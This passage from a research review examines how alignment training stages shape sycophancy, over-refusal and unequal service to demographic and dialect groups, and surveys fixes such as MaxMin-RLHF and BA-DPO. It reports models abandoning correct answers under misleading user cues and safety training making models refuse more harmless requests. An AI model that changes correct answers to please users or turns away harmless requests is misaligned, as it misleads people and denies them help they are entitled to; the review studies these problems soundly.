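Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, partly test when models learn to follow irrelevant cues. They took multiple-choice questions and added a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a user's guess, an irrelevant fact or a false record of the model's earlier reply. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so a base model did not have to write a well-formed reply.

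In OLMo 2 7B, cues changed 5.3% of correct answers in the base model and 57.7% after SFT, the largest difference between any two released versions. The internal pattern that distinguished switched answers from unswitched ones after SFT was very similar to the one in the finished model. In three of the four other model families, the base version switched far less often than the finished one. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, the base version switched more often.

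In OLMo 2, the tendency to follow a user's cues rose most before the preference stage began. If that tendency depended mainly on raters' choices between answers, it should have risen most during the preference stage. The result therefore counts against the explanation that Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose, but not decisively. Gupta and colleagues examined the separate stages of only one model, and the cues they tested pointed to a particular answer, while a biography doesn't indicate which answer is right. A model might learn to accept a user's guess in SFT and to withhold answers from a Russian villager in the preference stage.

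SFT may also pass on raters' preferences indirectly, if some of the example answers the model imitates were written by another chatbot that learned from human raters. The evidence on refusals does not point to a single stage either. In Neuwinger and colleagues' safety training, SFT made models refuse more harmless requests, and DPO then reversed much of the increase. If Claude's training worked similarly, preference fine-tuning may have led it to wrongly turn away fewer users.

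## Changing the preference stage to narrow the gaps

Trying to narrow a gap can show what a training stage can change, unlike auditing a finished chatbot. If researchers start from the same SFT model, alter only the preference stage and get a different gap, that stage can affect the gap. It may not have caused the gap, since preference training might shrink a difference that pretraining created.

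### More languages in the preference data

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, started from Aya 23 8B, a model from the AI company Cohere that had been through SFT in 23 languages but not preference training. Any later change therefore came from the preference stage.

For "RLHF Can Speak Many Languages", researchers translated about 50,000 English prompts into 22 other languages and obtained two answers to each. One Cohere model answered in English and a program translated its answer, while a stronger multilingual model answered directly in the language. A reward model then chose between the two answers, and no speakers of these languages judged them. The reward model rejected the translated answer 91% of the time, so a model trained on this data mostly learned to avoid text that sounds translated.

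Dang and colleagues trained the model with DPO and with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 200 prompts per language. The table shows the trained model's win percentage minus its loss percentage. The columns for other languages average the 22 languages besides English.

| Preference data | DPO, English | DPO, other languages | Reinforcement learning, English | Reinforcement learning, other languages |
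|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 18.5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 22.0 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 18.3 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 8.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 26.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

With English data alone, DPO helped English far more than the other languages. Spreading the same number of prompts over 23 languages raised the average gain in the other languages from 2 points to 10. English seems to have done worse under DPO with this mix than with English data alone, but each English figure has a sampling error of about 12 points either way, so the difference is uncertain. Under reinforcement learning, English gained more from the multilingual mixes than from English data alone.

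Languages can also benefit without any preference data of their own. After reinforcement learning on five languages, the 18 languages missing from that data had an average net gain of 19.4 points. But the model had already learned all 18 in SFT. Aya's 23 languages also don't include Bengali or Swahili, so this result is weak evidence about the languages that chatbots serve worst.

Languages the model handled less well did not consistently catch up. Of the 15 languages for which Dang and colleagues give knowledge scores, Hindi had the lowest score and the largest gain from reinforcement learning on the biggest dataset, at 36 points. Among the other 14, languages with lower scores did not tend to gain more. A win over the model's own earlier answer is also a poor measure of catching up, because a bad answer is easier to improve on.

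On the knowledge test, the model answered 54.6% of questions correctly in English and 39.7% in Hindi before preference training, a gap of 14.9 points. The gap was still 14.9 points after DPO and was 14.2 after reinforcement learning. Multilingual preference data improved the answers that GPT-4 Turbo evaluated but barely changed the knowledge gap, just as the preference stage had little effect on accuracy in most of the earlier comparisons.

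### Keeping disagreement in the ratings

Developers can also change how they combine conflicting judgements. Ali and colleagues had about three ratings of each answer, and in 85% of cases the raters did not all choose the same point on the five-point scale. The researchers prepared their toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models with DPO on each version:

| Ratings used for training | Average fall in toxicity score |
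|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating of each answer | 0.229 |
| The most common rating of each answer | 0.158 |
| One person's rating of each answer | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Preserving disagreement reportedly reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. That figure comes from dividing one reduction in toxicity by the other (0.242 / 0.158), both as scored by GPT-4o mini. It does not mean that a gap between groups shrank by 53%.

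It also doesn't show that disagreement itself was what helped. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings to learn from as keeping one per answer, and requiring unanimity discarded about 85% of the answers. Quantity cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and worked nearly as well as keeping everything. But majority voting is crude with three raters and five options, because all three raters can choose different options, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. That may be why majority voting did little better than using one person's rating.

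In theory, majority voting would still be expected to hurt minorities. In the earlier example of two groups, 58% of all judgements favoured answer 1. If random panels of three vote on each pair, answer 1 wins about 62% of the time, and larger panels bring the figure closer to 100%. Training on individual judgements keeps it at 58%.

The raters in this experiment were real people, but Ali and colleagues did not test whether any group preferred the resulting models. Much of the disagreement was also between members of the same group. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.35 among White raters, 0.44 among Black raters and 0.38 among both women and men. Keeping every rating therefore mostly preserves differences between individuals.

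### Rewarding the worst-off group

More data from a minority does not stop a majority from outvoting it, so some researchers change the objective instead. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model r_g to each group's judgements, then trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

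Suppose group A makes up 80% of users and group B 20%, and there are three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average over all users | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| B's favourite | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the penalty is too weak to matter, maximising the average reward selects A's favourite, while MaxMin selects the compromise. With the compromise, each member of group B gains 0.6, each member of group A loses 0.4, and the average over all users falls from 0.8 to 0.6. MaxMin does not take group size into account, so it would choose the same answer if group B made up 1% of users, lowering the average from 0.99 to 0.6. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether one cares more about the worst-off or about total benefit.

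The rule also requires rewards that are comparable between groups, and preference data alone do not make them comparable. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards has no effect in ordinary RLHF, but in MaxMin it can change which group counts as worst off. If all of group B's rewards were 0.7 higher, the rule would select A's favourite 70% of the time and the compromise 30%, although nobody's preferences had changed. Developers must therefore choose a common scale, and that choice is partly a decision about fairness.

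Mukherjee and colleagues object that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a small minority, because the group's separate reward model has little data to learn from. The least reliable reward model then guides training. If, in the example, a few unusual judgements led developers to estimate group B's reward for the compromise as 0.1 instead of 0.6, MaxMin would alternate equally between the two favourites. Both groups would then get 0.5 on average instead of 0.6, so an error about the minority can harm the majority too.

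SharedRep-RLHF, an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, first uses everyone's judgements to learn traits shared by the groups' preferences, then learns how each group weighs those traits. Its reported win rates are up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's on several language tasks. The method should help most when groups share many tastes. The groups in the film-review experiment were simulated, so it is unclear how much real dialect or ethnic groups would gain. Win rates against MaxMin-RLHF also do not show what the majority loses compared with ordinary RLHF.

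Separate rewards can narrow the gap without making any group worse off. Gopinadh and colleagues propose preference-aware RLHF, which keeps different kinds of preference apart when it learns rewards. In their simulation, average accuracy rose from 46.9% under a single reward model to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. With that average and gap, every group's accuracy must be at least 58.3%. The best-served group had only 56.2% under the single reward model, so all three groups gained.

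This result measures how well simulated annotators' choices can be predicted, and the baseline, a single reward model, did worse than guessing. Separate rewards also leave open what a chatbot should do for a user whose preferences are unknown. It must either identify which reward applies or combine the rewards again, using an average, a MaxMin rule or some other method.

### Constraining the reward model

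Choi and colleagues keep a single reward model but limit how unequally it may treat groups. For each group g, let q_g be the average probability that the model assigns to the answer people actually preferred. Their simplest constraint is

$$|q_A - q_B| \le \gamma,$$

where γ is the largest difference the developer will tolerate. During training, a penalty grows for as long as the model violates the constraint. A second version compares groups separately among the pairs the model ranks correctly and those it ranks incorrectly. A third compares them within levels of another characteristic that may legitimately matter. For an educational chatbot, for example, a developer might let age influence the advice but not gender.

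A model could meet this constraint by getting worse for the better-served group, as it could with the accuracy parity that Gowaikar and colleagues recommend. Only the ordinary preference loss pushes it to improve for the worse-served group instead.

Choi and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when they tested the method by predicting employment from American census records. The simplest constraint cut the gap it targets from 3.7 to 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.9%. It barely changed the gap measured by the second version, which went from 11.2 to 11.1 points, so a developer must decide which kind of equality matters. The records came from real people, but predicting employment is very different from ranking chatbot answers. Choi and colleagues also report that several language models showed less bias and gave fewer harmful answers with no loss of quality, but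 they tested the models on benchmarks, not with users from each group.

### Subtracting a known bias

Ferrara and colleagues correct the judgements' effect on the chatbot without a reward model. Ordinary DPO treats every choice as evidence of quality. Their method, BA-DPO, allows annotator k to have a bias θ_k towards answers with some declared attribute, such as a woman's name in the signature:

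$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

Here δ is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. Suppose two answers are equally good, but annotators choose the one signed by a woman 73% of the time. To fit that rate, ordinary DPO needs a reward difference of 1, while BA-DPO can set θ to 1 and leave the rewards equal. BA-DPO also gives more weight to choices that go against the estimated bias, because they are stronger evidence of quality.

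In the experiment with simulated annotators, ordinary DPO had raised the share of women's names from about half to more than 96%. BA-DPO kept it to 54.9% in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 49.2% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For names associated with Black people, the shares were 60.8% and 55.5%, compared with about 99% under DPO. With the signatures removed, a separate reward model scored BA-DPO's answers about as highly as DPO's, so removing the planted bias caused no loss of quality that this model could detect.

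Ferrara and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the groups of annotators whose choices the model fits worst, but this removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. Reweighting groups can help when they disagree, but it does little to correct a bias that most of them share. MaxMin-RLHF would probably have the same limitation, because it treats each group's judgements as a true account of what that group wants.

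The correction was less complete with real annotators' judgements of ordinary chatbot answers, where BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. Ferrara and colleagues do not consider this a failure, because longer answers are sometimes better and nobody knows the right length.

The same uncertainty affects social attributes. Comparisons can show that one annotator favours an attribute more than another does, but Ferrara and colleagues prove that they cannot determine the average bias across annotators. If everyone prefers answers with the attribute, they may share a prejudice or those answers may really be better, and the data fit both explanations equally well. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute at roughly the same rate as in the SFT model's answers, which preserves any bias that model already had. A developer can choose another target, such as 50%, but has to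 justify it with something other than the comparison data.

BA-DPO also corrects only biases that developers think to declare, and only when they concern attributes that differ between the two answers. A user's dialect is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the formula. Developers might instead declare a combination of attributes, such as a refusal in reply to a request in AAL. That would discount annotators' excess preference for such refusals, but no experiment seems to have tried it.

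### Repairs through supervised training

Some evidence favours acting outside the preference stage. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared SFT with DPO on a task about occupational stereotypes. The model had to complete sentences such as "The nurse was", each time using at least one word for assertiveness, such as "confident", and one for warmth, such as "caring". The prompt did not mention this requirement, so the model had to learn it from training.

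Both methods started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used 750 items covering 15 occupations. The SFT items were balanced sentences, and the DPO items were pairs of a preferred balanced sentence and a rejected unbalanced one. After SFT, 99.9% of completions met the requirement, compared with about 4.5% after DPO. Of the DPO model's completions, 66% contained no word from either list.

The experiment doesn't support Mahesh's broad conclusion that preference learning cannot teach a model to combine two requirements. A reward can be higher for sentences with both kinds of word, and the exact solution of the RLHF objective would then make those sentences more common. But the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected sentences change relative to each other. If the preferred sentence becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely,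 the loss improves even though the model now writes both less often. SFT directly raises the probability of the wanted sentence. The task was also easy for SFT here, because a program built the examples from 18 templates and the same word lists that Mahesh used for scoring.

The result supports using SFT to introduce behaviour that a model rarely shows, before preference training refines it. It provides little evidence about unequal service, because the sentences describe occupations and no users or demographic groups took part. A sentence can also contain both kinds of word without treating a nurse or an engineer fairly.

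Kondapally and colleagues used a form of supervised training, counterfactual fine-tuning, to reduce dialect prejudice. They had a model rate standard English tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, then trained it to give each tweet's AAL version the same scores. Because the standard English ratings are the target for both dialects, the model need not treat speakers of standard English any worse.

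The training reduced some differences when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it saw both versions side by side. Kondapally and colleagues give two lists of the traits that improved, and only sophistication appears in both, so it is hard to say which stereotypes the method reliably weakens. They also instructed the model to avoid bias, which often helped, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

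The model rated the writers of real AAL tweets, who were not its users. A model could learn to give equal politeness scores and still misread a user's request in AAL. Equal rudeness scores may also be wrong where the translation left out a tweet's swearing.

### The need for group labels

For most of these repairs, developers need to know which group an annotator, a prompt or a user belongs to. They can identify language from the text, but for race, religion or politics they must ask people or guess, and both raise objections.

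Asking raises a privacy problem, because people may not want an AI company to hold these facts. BA-DPO adds more sensitive information, since it can estimate each annotator's bias. In the simulation, these estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 or higher. Applied to real workers, the method could produce a list of who is prejudiced about what. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating the annotators' identifiers and the estimates as personal data.

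Developers need demographic details from far fewer people than use their chatbots, and annotators can agree or refuse to provide them. Ali and colleagues let participants withhold any demographic detail, and only 32 of 1,095 withheld their ethnicity, although people who object strongly may avoid such studies. Some repairs also work without identifying annotators. A version of BA-DPO with one shared bias for all annotators removed nearly as much of the shift towards certain names as the version that estimated each annotator's bias separately.

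Guessing a user's group avoids having to ask for it but introduces errors and stereotypes. Choi and colleagues suggest that a classifier could supply the group labels or that a language model could infer them from the prompt. Yet the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested rarely identified Black users from requests in AAL. A classifier built for this purpose might do better, but it would still miss Black users who write in standard English and mislabel AAL speakers who are not Black.

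Such mistakes also make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose two equally large groups differ in accuracy by 10 percentage points, and a classifier assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. The measured gap is then only 6 points. A developer who tolerates a measured gap of 3 points would accept a real gap of 5 points.

Even correct labels can encourage stereotyping if a chatbot uses them to infer what a person wants. Demographic labels predict individual judgements poorly, and a Black user may share few preferences with the average Black annotator. But a developer can use labels to measure a gap during training without giving them to the finished chatbot. Choi and colleagues include a version in which the reward model never receives the group as an input. The chatbot then has no label to use in tailoring its answers, though they may still vary with a user's name or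 dialect.

Developers could also group annotators by the answers they choose, as Gopinadh and colleagues do with preferences for concise, detailed and technical answers. This fits individuals better than demographic labels do and reveals less about them. But developers would still need some demographic labels, because they can't test whether the resulting chatbot still gives AAL speakers worse answers without knowing which testers speak AAL.
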